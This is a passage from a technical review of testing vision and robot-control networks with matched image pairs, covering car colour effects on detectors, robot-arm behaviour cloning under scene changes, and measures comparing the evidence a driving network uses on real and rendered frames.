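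Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei also tried to remove the dependence on colour. They added a branch that predicts colour from the network's internal features, and adjusted those features to make the prediction fail. The overlap on inverted images rose only to 13.7, with no loss on normal ones. When they trained on SYNTHIA, a rendered city, recolouring harmed performance much less, even without the added branch. They suggest that SYNTHIA's wide range of lighting may be the reason. If so, rendered training images need not make colour dependence worse, provided the lighting varies enough.

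### White cars in a simulated street

Repainting individual cars requires a simulator. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) built a street in the Webots simulator with parked cars and a pedestrian who steps out between them. They varied the colour (red, green, blue, white or black) and model (one of five) of five of the cars, as well as the pedestrian's clothes, the fog, the starting positions and the walking speed. The detector had been trained first on real KITTI photographs and then on rendered images.

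The settings allow about 31 billion combinations. The group used a covering array, a short list of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once, and needed only 47 tests. In one of them, the detector missed a white car ahead, but the controller steered around it. A search that changed only the positions and the walking speed then found a case where the same failure led to a rear-end collision.

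A covering array is good at finding failures but not at explaining them, because two tests that differ in a car's colour usually differ in most other settings too. Tuncali and colleagues also do not break down their results by colour. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), which uses the same framework, comes closer to a controlled comparison, with four images in which every object keeps its position and orientation. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers are blue, the detector finds both the car and the pedestrian. When the car and trousers are white, it misses the car. With a different model of car, also white, it finds the car but misses the pedestrian.

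The paper concludes that errors come from combinations of properties, so "white cars are invisible" is the wrong description. The car and the trousers changed colour together, so the images can't separate the two effects. Two more images, one of a white car with blue trousers and one of a blue car with white trousers, would have shown which change mattered in this scene.

### Generated cars on generated streets

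Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, compared colours on a much larger scale. Their method, BEV2EGO, produces street scenes without any 3D models of cars. It starts from a plan of a crossroads seen from above (a bird's-eye view, hence BEV), on which each car has a position and a heading. It then projects the plan into the view of a camera on the road. With focal length *f*, a point at sideways offset *X*, height *Y* and distance *Z* from the camera lands at

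*x* = *fX*/*Z*, *y* = *fY*/*Z*,

so a car twice as far away looks half as tall.

The cars are generated pictures, and another generative model supplies views of them from new angles. The correct view depends on a car's position as well as its rotation. A car turned by 45° shows its 45° view when it is straight ahead, but the camera may see it exactly side-on when it is off to one side. A diffusion model, which makes an image by removing random noise step by step, then generates everything around the cars, guided by a mask of the road and a text prompt such as "cars are driving near lake". The random seed sets the initial noise, so nine seeds give nine different surroundings for the same pair of cars.

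The group generated 1,200 scenes, each with two cars close together, and rendered every scene with nine seeds. They randomly chose the cars' types (from five), colours (from eleven), angles and sizes, as well as the background (from six) and the image resolution.

For each scene they computed a score meant as the probability that no sufficiently overlapping box carries the label "car". Write *p*ⱼ(γ) for the detector's highest confidence in "car" among boxes that overlap the true car by at least γ, in the image from seed *j*. The score is

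average over γ of [ 1 − medianⱼ *p*ⱼ(γ) ],

and lower is better. The colour results use γ = 0.5 alone. Suppose a detector's nine confidences are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 and 0. The median is 0.7 and the score is 0.3, or 30 on the study's scale of 0 to 100, although three of the nine images contain no acceptable box at all. The probability is also only the detector's own confidence. A cautious detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.6 scores 40.

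Boreiko and colleagues ran ten detectors. The table shows the detectors' average scores for the seven colours that also appear in the attribute study, along with each colour's share of vehicles in the three driving collections.

| Colour | Share in driving data | Coupe | Sedan | Sports car | Smart car | SUV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20–31% | 24.2 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Grey | 23% | 20.6 | 20.5 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 21.5 |
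| White | 20–26% | 24.4 | 38.1 | 30.5 | 32.7 | 25.7 |
| Red | 4–7% | 19.1 | 24.8 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Yellow | 3–6% | 22.3 | 26.5 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| Blue | 2–6% | 22.9 | 18.0 | 26.1 | 24.7 | 18.1 |
| Green | 0.6–1.5% | 24.1 | 29.6 | 28.2 | 30.9 | 20.1 |

Across all eleven colours, scores for coupes range from 19.1 for red to 27.0 for brown, and those for sedans from 18.0 for blue to 38.1 for white. No colour is best or worst for every type of car. Rarity does not predict difficulty either. Averaged over the five types, white is the hardest of these seven colours and blue the easiest, although white vehicles are at least three times as common as blue ones in all three collections. This is only a rough check, because eight of the ten detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs whose mix of car colours may differ from that of the three collections.

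The ranking also varies between detectors. Among coupes, Faster R-CNN does worst on brown cars, YOLOv5x6 on black ones and RT-DETR-l on green ones. Mask2Former, which was trained on street scenes, does worst on blue coupes, with a score of 28.7 against 7.0 for grey. The results are more consistent for sedans, where white is the worst colour for seven of the ten detectors.

### How much of this is paint

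The ten detectors were tested on the same images, so their agreement about white sedans is weaker evidence than it seems. A few scenes in which a white sedan is small, blurred or half hidden would raise all ten scores together. With 55 combinations of colour and type, each cell of the full table covers only about 22 scenes, or 44 cars if both cars in a scene count. If scores for single cars had a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 44 would have a standard error of about 4.5, and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 6.4. The gap of 8 points between red and brown coupes could then easily be due to chance, especially as it is the widest gap among eleven colours. The gap of 20 points for sedans would be harder to attribute to chance.

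Chance matters this much because the study never repaints a whole set of cars, so the red coupes and the brown coupes appear in different scenes, at different distances and behind different neighbours. In one of the study's examples, hiding a car slightly more cut a detector's confidence from 32% to zero. The nine seeds help to average out the effect of the surroundings within a scene, but not the effect of differences in position or size between scenes.

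Outpainting (painting the surroundings) can also alter the cars. Boreiko and colleagues compared four methods and found that one tended to enlarge the cars and another changed their colours. They chose a combination that kept the outlines best and preserved the pixels about as well as any alternative. This reduces the problem, but a method that preserves cars well on average may still alter white cars and blue cars differently.

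A few single cases look more like fixed-state pairs. Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car near a lake, partly hidden by a green SUV, as a boat. When Boreiko and colleagues changed the car's colour, the label became "car" with high confidence. Elsewhere, changing pink to red and white to grey also fixed a failure. But the group started from scenes on which a detector did badly, where almost any change has a good chance of helping. Uncovering more of the sports car also worked, as did raising the resolution in other scenes. The painting model also receives the car's pixels as input, so changing the car's colour can also change its surroundings, even with the same seed. A fair count would start from randomly chosen scenes and include the cases in which a new colour makes the detector miss the car.

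The researchers checked whether the effect of hiding one car behind another carries over to real photographs, but they didn't check this for colour or any other effect. Across ten detectors, the rank correlation between generated and real images was 0.66.

### Detectors trained in a simulator

All ten of these detectors learned from real photographs, so the table can't show the effect of training on simulated images. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) come closest to measuring that effect in *Causal Scene BERT*. They trained detectors from scratch on CARLA images alone, then took 10,000 test scenes, changed one thing in each and rendered it again. They scored each image from 0 to 1 by combining confidence and overlap, and counted how often an edit shifted the score by at least 0.2. The score shifted that much in 24.4% of swaps involving one bicycle model, 6.4% of those involving a Cybertruck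 and 1.0% of those involving one Mercedes model.

They traced several weaknesses to the training images. Bicycles were rare, the town's layout meant that few cars appeared mid-turn, and the simulated traffic seldom included cars facing the camera. The edits covered vehicle type, rotation, location and weather, but not colour, because the scene descriptions that the method edits don't record a car's paint. Swapping a car for a bicycle also changes the correct box and may uncover whatever stood behind the car, so the images before and after the swap are not a fixed-state pair.

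More recent work does not fill this gap. *PaniCar* (2025) examines how flashing emergency lights disturb detectors. It reports a similar pattern in Faster R-CNN's confidence for every vehicle colour tested, but this result is more about the lights than the car's colour. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) trained a current detector, YOLO26m, on 4,748 CARLA images. The detector's boxes had an average overlap of 0.538 with objects in real roadside images, compared with 0.799 when the same detector was trained on COCO. Such a large general loss would make a colour test on real photographs hard to interpret, so it makes sense to test such a detector first on images from its own simulator.

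A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no strict test of a simulation-trained detector on two images of a scene in which only one car's colour changes.

### Hard to see or merely unfamiliar

The test would be simple to set up in CARLA, which can hold the street, the weather, the camera and the car's model and position fixed while a script changes only the colour. The tester would render each scene in every colour and record whether the detector finds the car, leaving out vehicles whose colour is informative, such as fire engines. Like the sign test with its two urban backgrounds, this test needs a trivial change for comparison, in this case a barely different shade of the original paint.

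If a detector finds a car in one image but misses it in another where only the car's colour differs, there are two possible explanations. One is that the car is hard to see. A black car on dark asphalt has a faint outline, so even a detector with no colour bias might miss it, as a person might. Fernández Llorca and colleagues similarly attribute the reported correlation between a car's colour and its crash risk to how visible the car is to human drivers. The other explanation is that the car is easy enough to see, but the detector has learned to associate cars with other colours.

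Measuring contrast helps to separate these. If *L* is average brightness, one simple measure is

*C* = |*L*(car) − *L*(road)| ÷ (*L*(car) + *L*(road)).

On a road of brightness 60, a dark car of brightness 20 and a light car of brightness 180 both have a contrast of 0.5, so if the detector finds the light car and misses the dark one, this kind of contrast is not the reason. Changing the road provides a second check. Poor visibility should make dark cars hard to find on dark roads and light cars hard to find on pale roads, whereas a learned expectation about car colour should make the same colour harder to detect on both. Contrast alone doesn't explain the BEV2EGO scores well, since grey cars should blend into asphalt but are among the easiest to detect. Black and white cars may be harder to detect because very dark or very light paint hides the lines of the windows and doors, but the published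 averages can't confirm this.

The two causes can also work together, because a faint outline can expose a colour shortcut without being the whole cause of the error. Their effects could be separated by training two detectors in the same simulator, one on mostly dark cars and the other on mostly light ones, and testing both on the same images. Every car is equally visible to both detectors, so if one misses the light cars and the other misses the dark ones, the difference must come from the colours in their training data.

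## Robot arms that fail when the table changes

A neural network that controls a robot arm responds to an image with a movement, and the movement changes the next image. If a tablecloth causes one wrong prediction, the arm may end up in a position from which it fails the rest of the task. In July 2026, D'urso and colleagues at the Australian research agency CSIRO used fixed-state pairs to test two simulated robots and then to decide which extra training data the robots needed. They call the method Counterfactual Nuisance Behaviour Cloning.

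### Learning by copying

Behaviour cloning treats control as ordinary supervised learning. A person or a script performs the task many times while the system records the camera image, the robot's joint positions and the action at each time step. A network then learns to predict the action from the image and the joint positions. The training data includes no description of the task and no labels showing which parts of the image matter.

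The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how the method's errors compound, a well-known weakness. A slightly wrong action takes the robot to a position that the demonstrations rarely or never include, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Both of CSIRO's robots used ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a network that reduces this problem by predicting a sequence of actions at once. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues introduced ACT in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) and found that average success on two simulated tasks rose from 1% with one action per prediction to 44% with 100.

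The CSIRO study also uses one of those tasks, cube transfer. One arm picks up a cube and hands it to a second arm, whose gripper has only about 1 cm of clearance. D'urso and colleagues trained a network for this task on 50 demonstrations. They used 200 for the other task, in which a single arm stacks a green cube on a yellow one. In scenes that looked like the training scenes, the networks succeeded 96% of the time at cube transfer and 90% at stacking.

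### Twenty-two altered scenes

The researchers then changed the scene in four ways. They recoloured the table and background, moved the light (and so the shadows), placed irrelevant blue objects at various distances from the target, and altered the surface directly under the cubes, for instance with a patch of grey cloth. Each change had four levels of severity, making 16 conditions, and six combinations of changes brought the total to 22. The results table gives success rates over 100 new episodes per condition.

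| Change to the scene | Cube transfer | Cube stacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 90% |
| Table and background | 9% | 71% |
| Light and shadows | 44% | 57% |
| Irrelevant objects | 33% | 0% |
| Surface under the cubes | 22% | 41% |
| Mixtures | 39% | 3% |
| Average of all 22 conditions | 30% | 32% |

The two tasks have nearly equal averages but different weaknesses. Recolouring the table almost always ruins cube transfer and does much less harm to stacking, while adding irrelevant objects makes stacking fail every time. Five of the six mixtures include a changed table or background at one of the two strongest levels, yet cube transfer succeeds more often with them than with that change alone. Some changes seem to offset others, so the number of changes doesn't reliably predict how much harm they do.

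Most of these failures are probably not shortcuts in the strict sense. The clean demonstrations share one visual setting, so the colour of the table was constant and could not have been correlated with the right movement. The network also saw no examples from which to learn that the colour could vary. A fixed-state pair reveals the sensitivity, but not whether a spurious correlation caused it.

In an earlier study from the same organisation, *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ACT on cube transfer with six extra cubes that had the same colours and positions in every demonstration. When they removed the extra cubes, success fell from 89% to 23%, although the scene was now simpler. Domain randomisation of the cubes' colours and positions gave only 34% success in the scene without extra cubes.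 When the number of extra cubes also varied evenly from one to six during training, success in that scene was 91%.

### Action drift

To find such weaknesses without running the robot, D'urso and colleagues turned moments from the recorded demonstrations into fixed-state pairs, each with a clean image, an altered image and the same joint positions for both. They then measured the action drift. If *a*ᶜ is the network's predicted action for the clean image and *a*ⁿ its predicted action for the altered one, the drift over a stretch of time steps *T* is

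*d* = (1/|*T*|) Σₜ ‖ *N*(*a*ⁿₜ) − *N*(*a*ᶜₜ) ‖,

where *N* rescales each component by its usual spread. The whole procedure covered 44,000 samples for cube transfer and 26,125 for stacking, and took about 15 minutes on one graphics card.

Conditions with more drift generally had higher failure rates. The Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.88 for cube transfer and 0.95 for stacking. Both values are high, given that measuring drift involves no trial runs. The stacking correlation may be high partly because the robot arm failed almost every time in ten of the 22 conditions (the four levels of irrelevant objects and the six mixtures). Separating those ten from the rest would already produce a substantial correlation. Both correlations also use averages over whole conditions, so they don't show that drift can predict whether a particular attempt will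 fail.

### Choosing what to train on

The researchers next asked which altered images would best repair each network. Each candidate was a short stretch of demonstration shown under one altered appearance and labeled with the demonstrator's original actions. Choosing the candidates with the largest drift may yield many examples of the same fault, and the network learns little more from twenty images that make the arm swing left than from five.

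The method therefore also records how the action changed. For each component of the action, it computes the mean, the standard deviation, the mean absolute value and the largest absolute value of the change over the stretch. With two arms and 14 components, that gives a list *r* of 56 numbers. After standardising these lists, it scores the similarity of candidates *i* and *j* as

*A*ᵢⱼ = exp( −‖*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ‖² / 2σ² ),

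which is 1 for identical responses and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ is the median distance between candidates.

It then builds the training set one example at a time. Let *m*ⱼ be the similarity between candidate *j* and the most similar example chosen so far (0 at the start), and let *d*ᵢ now be candidate *i*'s drift divided by the average drift. The score for adding candidate *i* is

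*g*(*i*) = *d*ᵢ Σⱼ *d*ⱼ [ max(*m*ⱼ, *A*ᵢⱼ) − *m*ⱼ ].

A candidate scores well if its drift is large and it resembles other high-drift candidates that the chosen examples do not yet represent.

Suppose there are three candidates. Two make the arm swing left, with drifts of 1.2 and 1.1, and one makes the gripper close early, with a drift of 0.7. The two swings have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the early grip. In the first round the scores are 2.71, 2.48 and 0.65, so the method selects the stronger swing. In the second round the weaker swing scores 1.1 × 1.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.12 and the early grip scores 0.7 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.44, so the method selects the early grip. Selecting by drift alone would have picked both swings.

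D'urso and colleagues then continued training each network on its clean demonstrations mixed with the selected examples, 20 for cube transfer and 30 for stacking. The table compares the results with those from other ways of choosing examples. "Unseen" refers to changes of the same four kinds that were absent from the candidate pool, such as new colours, shadow angles and object shapes.

| Added examples | Transfer: average of 22 | Transfer: worst | Transfer: unseen | Stacking: average of 22 | Stacking: worst | Stacking: unseen |
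|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 4% | 2% | 32% | 0% | 4% |
| 20 or 30 at random | 56% | 7% | 11% | 60% | 10% | 42% |
| 20 or 30 with largest drift | 74% | 20% | 32% | 63% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 or 30 with varied responses | 96% | 53% | 57% | 76% | 20% | 48% |
| 500 at random | 100% | 100% | 90% | 89% | 75% | 57% |

The choice of examples matters a great deal in cube transfer. Random choice also reduced success in the clean scene from 96% to 80%, while success with the varied set was 97%. The varied set has a smaller advantage in stacking, and it nearly disappears under unseen changes, where the difference between 48% and 44% could easily be due to chance. Each figure for a repaired network is an average of three training runs, and the researchers do not claim statistical significance.

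Some of the benefit may come from including more of the 22 conditions. If all of them are equally common in the pool, 20 random draws will include only about 13 on average, so the network will be tested on the other nine or so without having trained on them. For stacking, the researchers also tried a random choice balanced across the kinds of change. It reached 63%, so balance alone explains little of the gain there. They report no such comparison for cube transfer, which had the larger gain.

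When all 30 stacking examples came from one kind of change that the network was known to handle badly, the network improved on that kind, but its success rate was still zero in at least one of the 22 conditions.

The method has limited practical value in a simulator, where 500 random examples take little more effort to produce than 20 chosen ones and gave better results on every measure in the table (bottom row). Careful selection is worthwhile when each example takes up someone's time, as when a person has to guide a real arm through the task. D'urso and colleagues suggest using drift to decide which scenes to set up for such demonstrations, but they have not tried this on a real robot.

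### One step and a whole episode

Drift compares single predictions, but success depends on hundreds of them in a row. Other methods for choosing data are designed to account for the whole episode. For instance, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses influence functions to estimate how each demonstration affects performance when the robot acts on its own predictions.

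A large drift can be harmless, because a gripper can often grip a cube from either of two sides. If a new tablecloth makes the network switch sides, the predicted action changes a lot but the grasp may work just as well. D'urso and colleagues recommend averaging over several predictions when a network chooses at random between valid actions, because even two predictions from the same image can then differ.

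A small drift can also be serious. In the stacking task, each action tells the gripper how far to move from its current position. If a cloth shifts every predicted movement 1 mm to the left, the gripper will be 20 mm off after 20 steps unless the network corrects for it. If the shift alternates between left and right, the gripper ends up where it should. Drift is the same in both cases because the formula uses only the size of each difference.

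How quickly such errors grow depends on the task. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, slightly disturbed one action in a simulated episode, replayed the rest unchanged, and measured how the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs changed. In three tasks, the median exponential growth rate was between 0.009 and 0.017 per step, which multiplies the gap by about 1.2 to 1.5 over the 24 steps measured. For most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify, but clear growth was more common than clear shrinkage. Letting the network predict again after every step rarely turned growth into shrinkage. Growth was usually fastest at the start, so these rates can't be extrapolated to a whole episode.

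The effect of an error also depends on when it happens. Action error is the difference between the predicted action and the demonstrator's. Most of a demonstration consists of movements such as carrying an object through the air, where precision hardly matters, and these dominate the average error. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counted only short critical stretches such as the grasp, and adjusted for how the robot carries out its predictions. Together, these changes strengthened the rank correlation between error and success from −0.61 to −0.87 across 27 simulated policies. Action drift probably has the same weakness as average action error, because it counts a given change equally during a grasp and on the way to it.

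Some failures do not show up in recorded demonstrations. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared action error with the results of 930 attempts to pick up a ball with an inexpensive real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position, which could not happen in the held-out demonstrations because the demonstrator always moved. The comparison between policies is not entirely fair, since Cowling measured their errors over different numbers of steps. Still, drift measured along demonstrations would also miss this failure, because an arm that never starts could have low drift on every recorded image.

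Reducing drift does not guarantee that a robot succeeds, just as a flip rate of zero does not guarantee that a classifier is accurate. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained ACT to put an object into a container, then added objects and containers that resembled the right ones. They compared one network trained on images with pasted-in distractors with another that also had its attention guided and was shown a cropped picture of its target. The first network's internal state shifted less in response to distractors (0.0011 against 0.0125), but it placed only 66% of the objects it had lifted. The second placed 100% and kept a clearer internal record of where the container was.

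### When an added object changes the task

Recolouring a table leaves every object where it was, but adding a block or a cloth physically changes the scene. A block near the target might obstruct the arm, and a thick cloth would raise the cubes. For these pairs, "same state" means that the original movement would still complete the task, so whether two scenes count as the same depends on the task. D'urso and colleagues restricted their changes by hand to keep this true, and they do not claim it would hold for every object or cloth.

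The results support the judgement that the demonstrators' original actions still worked with the added objects present. All 500 random examples used those actions as labels, so training on them should not have led to success if the objects had made the actions unworkable. After this training, the network for cube transfer succeeded in every condition, and the one for stacking succeeded at least 75% of the time.

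Objects that resemble the target cause a different problem. When Chavan and colleagues added three objects of the target's colour, the arm picked up the right object only 39% of the time. When it did, it lifted and placed the object about as reliably as before. The demonstrations had contained no competing objects, so choosing by colour fitted them as well as choosing by shape. More demonstrations of the same clean scene would not have distinguished these rules, but a few with a competing object in view could have.

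### Evidence from real arms

The CSIRO results come entirely from simulation, but real arms fail in similar ways. Chavan and colleagues ran standard ACT on a physical arm. In clean scenes, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on another. With several kinds of distractors present, it failed all 20 trials of each task.

*Predictive Red Teaming*, by Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), is the nearest equivalent on a real robot to choosing data by drift. The group used an image generator to edit photographs from the robot's cameras, adding coloured light, a different background or a person beside the table. They then measured how far the network's internal features for the edited images lay from those for normal ones, rather than comparing predicted actions. Over more than 500 real trials in 12 conditions, the predicted ranking of conditions correlated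 with the actual ranking at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for another.

They then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions that had scored worst in the test of the first policy. After training on this data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions, and it also improved under light and background colours that the new data did not include. The experiment did not include a policy trained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so it shows that the extra data helped but not how much choosing the worst conditions contributed.

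In one of the three conditions, the table's height changed by a few centimetres, which cut success from about 65% to about 10%. This changes the state, because the arm has to reach to a different height. A measure of how unusual an image looks can flag this kind of problem, but action drift would be misleading because the right action changes too.

Lighting is especially hard to transfer from a simulator to a real camera. The edited photographs in the DeepMind study changed the light without changing the shadows. Real cameras also adjust to the light they receive. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports that images from a real arm's cameras were barely darker when the room light was cut to about one eleventh. A simulator that darkened its images by the same factor would test a change that this arm's network would never see. Brightness changes that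 do appear in the image can have a large effect. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of another real arm, predictions stayed coherent when the images were badly degraded but diverged when their overall brightness shifted. Anyone using simulated pairs to rank lighting conditions for a real arm would first need to measure how its cameras respond to light.

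## The same street filmed and rendered

A simulated test of lighting or weather is useful for a real camera only if a model treats simulated images much as it treats real ones. One way to check is to rebuild a real recording in a simulator and run the same model on both versions. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (Gaidon, Wang and colleagues, 2016) did this with driving footage and called the simulated version Virtual KITTI. Ten years later, in two studies led from the University of Warwick, researchers used its successor to test whether a model that gives the same output for both versions also relies on the same parts of the scene.

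### Five drives rebuilt in a game engine

KITTI is a collection of video, laser scans and satellite positions recorded from a car in Karlsruhe, mostly in sunshine. Gaidon and colleagues chose five of its videos, including a crowded street, a forest road and a motorway, and rebuilt them in Unity, a commercial game engine. They took the camera's path and the position of every car from the recording. They had no such data for trees, buildings and side roads, so they placed those by hand, and they set the sun's position by comparing shadows with the video. Each reconstruction took about one person-day. A script then rendered the same drive in morning light, at sunset, under cloud, in fog and in heavy rain.

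This gives two kinds of pair. The first is a real frame and its rendered copy, or clone, which differ in textures, car models and camera noise, and also in where the trees stand. The second is two renderings of one moment, one in sunshine and one at sunset. They share every object and differ only in light, so they form a strict fixed-state pair. Pairs with fog or rain are less strict, because the weather hides distant cars as well as changing their appearance.

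The group tested two trackers, programs that find cars in each frame and link them into paths. Tracking accuracy starts from 100% and subtracts missed cars, false alarms and confused identities. One tracker averaged 81.7% on the real videos and 82.2% on the clones, and the other averaged 85.9% and 86.0%. The scores agree partly because the group chose tracker settings for each pair of videos that scored well on both and kept the gap small. Other measures differed more. The first tracker followed 73.9% of cars for most of their time in view in the real videos and 63.9% in the clones. The researchers attribute this gap mainly to inconsistent hand labelling of the real videos.

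When the same scenes were rendered in different conditions, the first tracker lost 2.8 points in morning light, 6.8 at sunset, 7.8 in rain and 45.2 in fog. In *Virtual KITTI 2*, Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020) kept every object and trajectory but replaced the rendering, and repeated the test with a newer detector. The loss at sunset was 7.5 points with the old images and 2.5 with the new ones, and the loss in rain was 29.8 with the old and 16.5 with the new. They warn that the two versions produce these conditions too differently to compare directly. A pair of this kind therefore measures sensitivity to one program's rain, which in the 2016 version was a simple particle effect that ignored water drops on the camera.

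Nothing moved between the versions, so comparing them also isolates the effect of rendering on training. A tracker scored 83.9% on seven real videos when its detector had trained on the five other real ones, 60.6% when it had trained on the old clones, and 71.5% when it had trained on the new clones. Better rendering alone therefore closed almost half of the gap. But a network that estimates distances from a single image did worse on the newer images. Its average relative error was 0.108 on one real drive, 0.157 on the drive's old clone and 0.226 on its new one.

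### Same output, different evidence

The flip rate, like other comparisons of outputs, can miss a shortcut when the model gives the same answer to both images for different reasons. Suppose the car in the braking-car example is red, and its brake lamp is clearly lit in the real image but too faint to make out in the rendered copy. The model answers "braking" both times, relying on the lamp in the real image and on the paint in the rendered one. The answer doesn't flip, but the rendered image doesn't test whether the model can detect a lit brake lamp.

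In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure for such cases called decisive-feature fidelity (DFF). It compares the regions of the two images that the output depends on, and they call agreement between those regions mechanism parity. Despite its name, DFF is a distance, so a high value means that the regions differ. The two later studies, also by Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, are *C-DFF* (October 2026) and *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (November 2026).

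Both test the same three systems without retraining them. The first is a steering regressor, a small convolutional network that predicts a steering angle from a 200 × 66 pixel image. The other two are outputs of a larger driving network called YOLOP. One marks the area where the car may drive, and the other marks the lane lines.

### How to make an evidence map

The method starts by reducing the system's output for an image *x* to one number, *s*(*x*). For the steering regressor this is the steering value, and for YOLOP it is the average probability over the whole marked area or set of lines. In the November study, the program sets a target 0.1 away from that number. It then adjusts the image's pixels step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

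*J*(*x*′) = (*s*(*x*′) − target)² + *w* × mean |*x*′ − *x*| + 0.001 × TV(*x*′).

The first term pulls the output towards the target, and the second keeps the change to the image small. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours a smooth result. The search takes 80 steps for steering and 60 for YOLOP. Halfway through, *w* rises from 0.1 to 0.5 for steering and to 0.3 for YOLOP, so that later steps remove unnecessary changes.

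The program then keeps the step with the smallest change to the image among those where the output had moved at least 80% of the way to the target. The evidence map records how much each pixel changed, averaged over the three colour channels. To compare two images, the program averages each map over a 16 × 16 grid and computes the DFF, which is the mean squared difference between corresponding cells.

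Like the saliency scores in the traffic-sign study, such a map describes a network's sensitivity to small changes in one image. It shows where such a change would alter the steering, but not what the network would do under a different sky. The smoothness term also applies to the whole altered image, not just the change, so blurring existing texture slightly improves the search's score. Real and rendered roads have different textures, which could make their maps differ slightly even if the network uses the same evidence in both.

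### From pixels to road and sky

A difference between two heat maps is hard to act on, so the October study converts each map into a profile of familiar things. A separate network, Mask2Former, labels every pixel as one of 19 classes such as road, building, car or sky. The program transfers the labels to the same 16 × 16 grid and computes the importance of each class *k* that appears there:

*c*ₖ = (sum of the map over cells labelled *k*) ÷ (number of cells labelled *k*).

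Classes that don't appear in an image get an importance of zero. The concept version of the measure, C-DFF, is the mean squared difference between the two lists of 19 numbers. Suppose road's importance falls from 0.020 in the real image to 0.010 in the rendered one, sky's rises from 0.005 to 0.015, and nothing else changes. The shifts are −0.01 and +0.01, so C-DFF is (0.0001 + 0.0001) ÷ 19, or about 0.00001. The published values are of this size or somewhat larger, so a small value doesn't mean that the model's evidence barely changed.

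Safaei and colleagues applied this to 2,126 KITTI frames and their Virtual KITTI 2 clones. They used three scenes for calibration and held out the forest road and the motorway. Terrain (+0.0097), walls and sky became more important for steering in the rendered images, while traffic signs (−0.0090), trucks and buildings became less important. The shifts for YOLOP were smaller. Its largest gain was 0.0030, for cars and poles in the drivable-area output. Buildings lost importance for all three systems. The researchers intend such a list to guide repairs to the simulator.

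The steering profile is weak evidence, however. In a check of 50 rendered images, the typical search for steering ended 0.404 from its target, though the study's tolerance was 0.08. At least half of those maps therefore show a change that did not produce the intended steering. The YOLOP searches typically ended within 0.01 of their targets.

### Where outputs agreed and evidence did not

The November study replaced the game engine's pictures with generated ones. Safaei and colleagues trained ten versions of an image generator to turn Virtual KITTI 2's colour-coded plans of a scene into pictures, and compared each picture with the real KITTI frame. They used 96 frames, ten generators and three systems, which gave 2,880 comparisons. They ranked these by how closely the pictures and outputs matched those from the real frames, and separately by how much the evidence differed. In 426 comparisons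 (14.8%), the match appeared good but the evidence differed greatly. Of these, 163 were for steering, 116 for drivable area and 147 for lane lines.

The count exceeds chance by a small but statistically significant amount. A rule based on ranks will always pick out some cases, and this one still picked out 13.5% of them when the group shuffled the evidence ranks at random. A "good match" is also relative. In the study's lane-line example, an agreement score of 0.20 out of 1 between the two outputs counted as high only because the average was 0.12.

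The correlations are more informative. If similar outputs usually came from similar evidence, output agreement and evidence distance would have a strong negative rank correlation. The first two columns of the table show the correlations the group found on the main frames and on 60 frames from the two held-out scenes.

| System | Output agreement and evidence distance, 96 frames | The same, held-out scenes | Evidence distance by two methods, held-out scenes |
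|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| YOLOP drivable area | −0.14 | −0.05 | 0.87 |
| YOLOP lane lines | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.11 |

Correlations this close to zero could mean that the maps capture something the outputs miss, or that the maps are mostly noise. The last column helps distinguish these explanations by showing whether the comparisons ranked alike when the group computed the evidence distance a second way, from the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. The rankings agreed for drivable area, but hardly at all for steering and lane lines. Those two systems supply 310 of the 426 cases, so a different way of making the maps would probably have picked out many other cases. Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for screening a whole set of images, not for scoring individual generators.

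The group had also trained nine of the ten generators to match the real frames' outputs, evidence or concept profiles. None of the nine matched the real frames' evidence significantly better than the plain generator did. The 2025 study had reported an improvement from adjusting a generator's settings, so the benefit may depend on the method of adjustment or on the stricter test.

### Planting a cue on purpose

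To test whether the measure responds when the evidence a network uses changes, the researchers built a network with a known shortcut. They retrained one copy of the steering network on images where the brightness of a small patch in the top left corner indicated the correct steering angle and the road did not. They retrained a second copy with an uninformative patch, so it had to keep using the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch to match the original network's prediction, so that both copies agreed with the original equally well (a score of 0.66 each).

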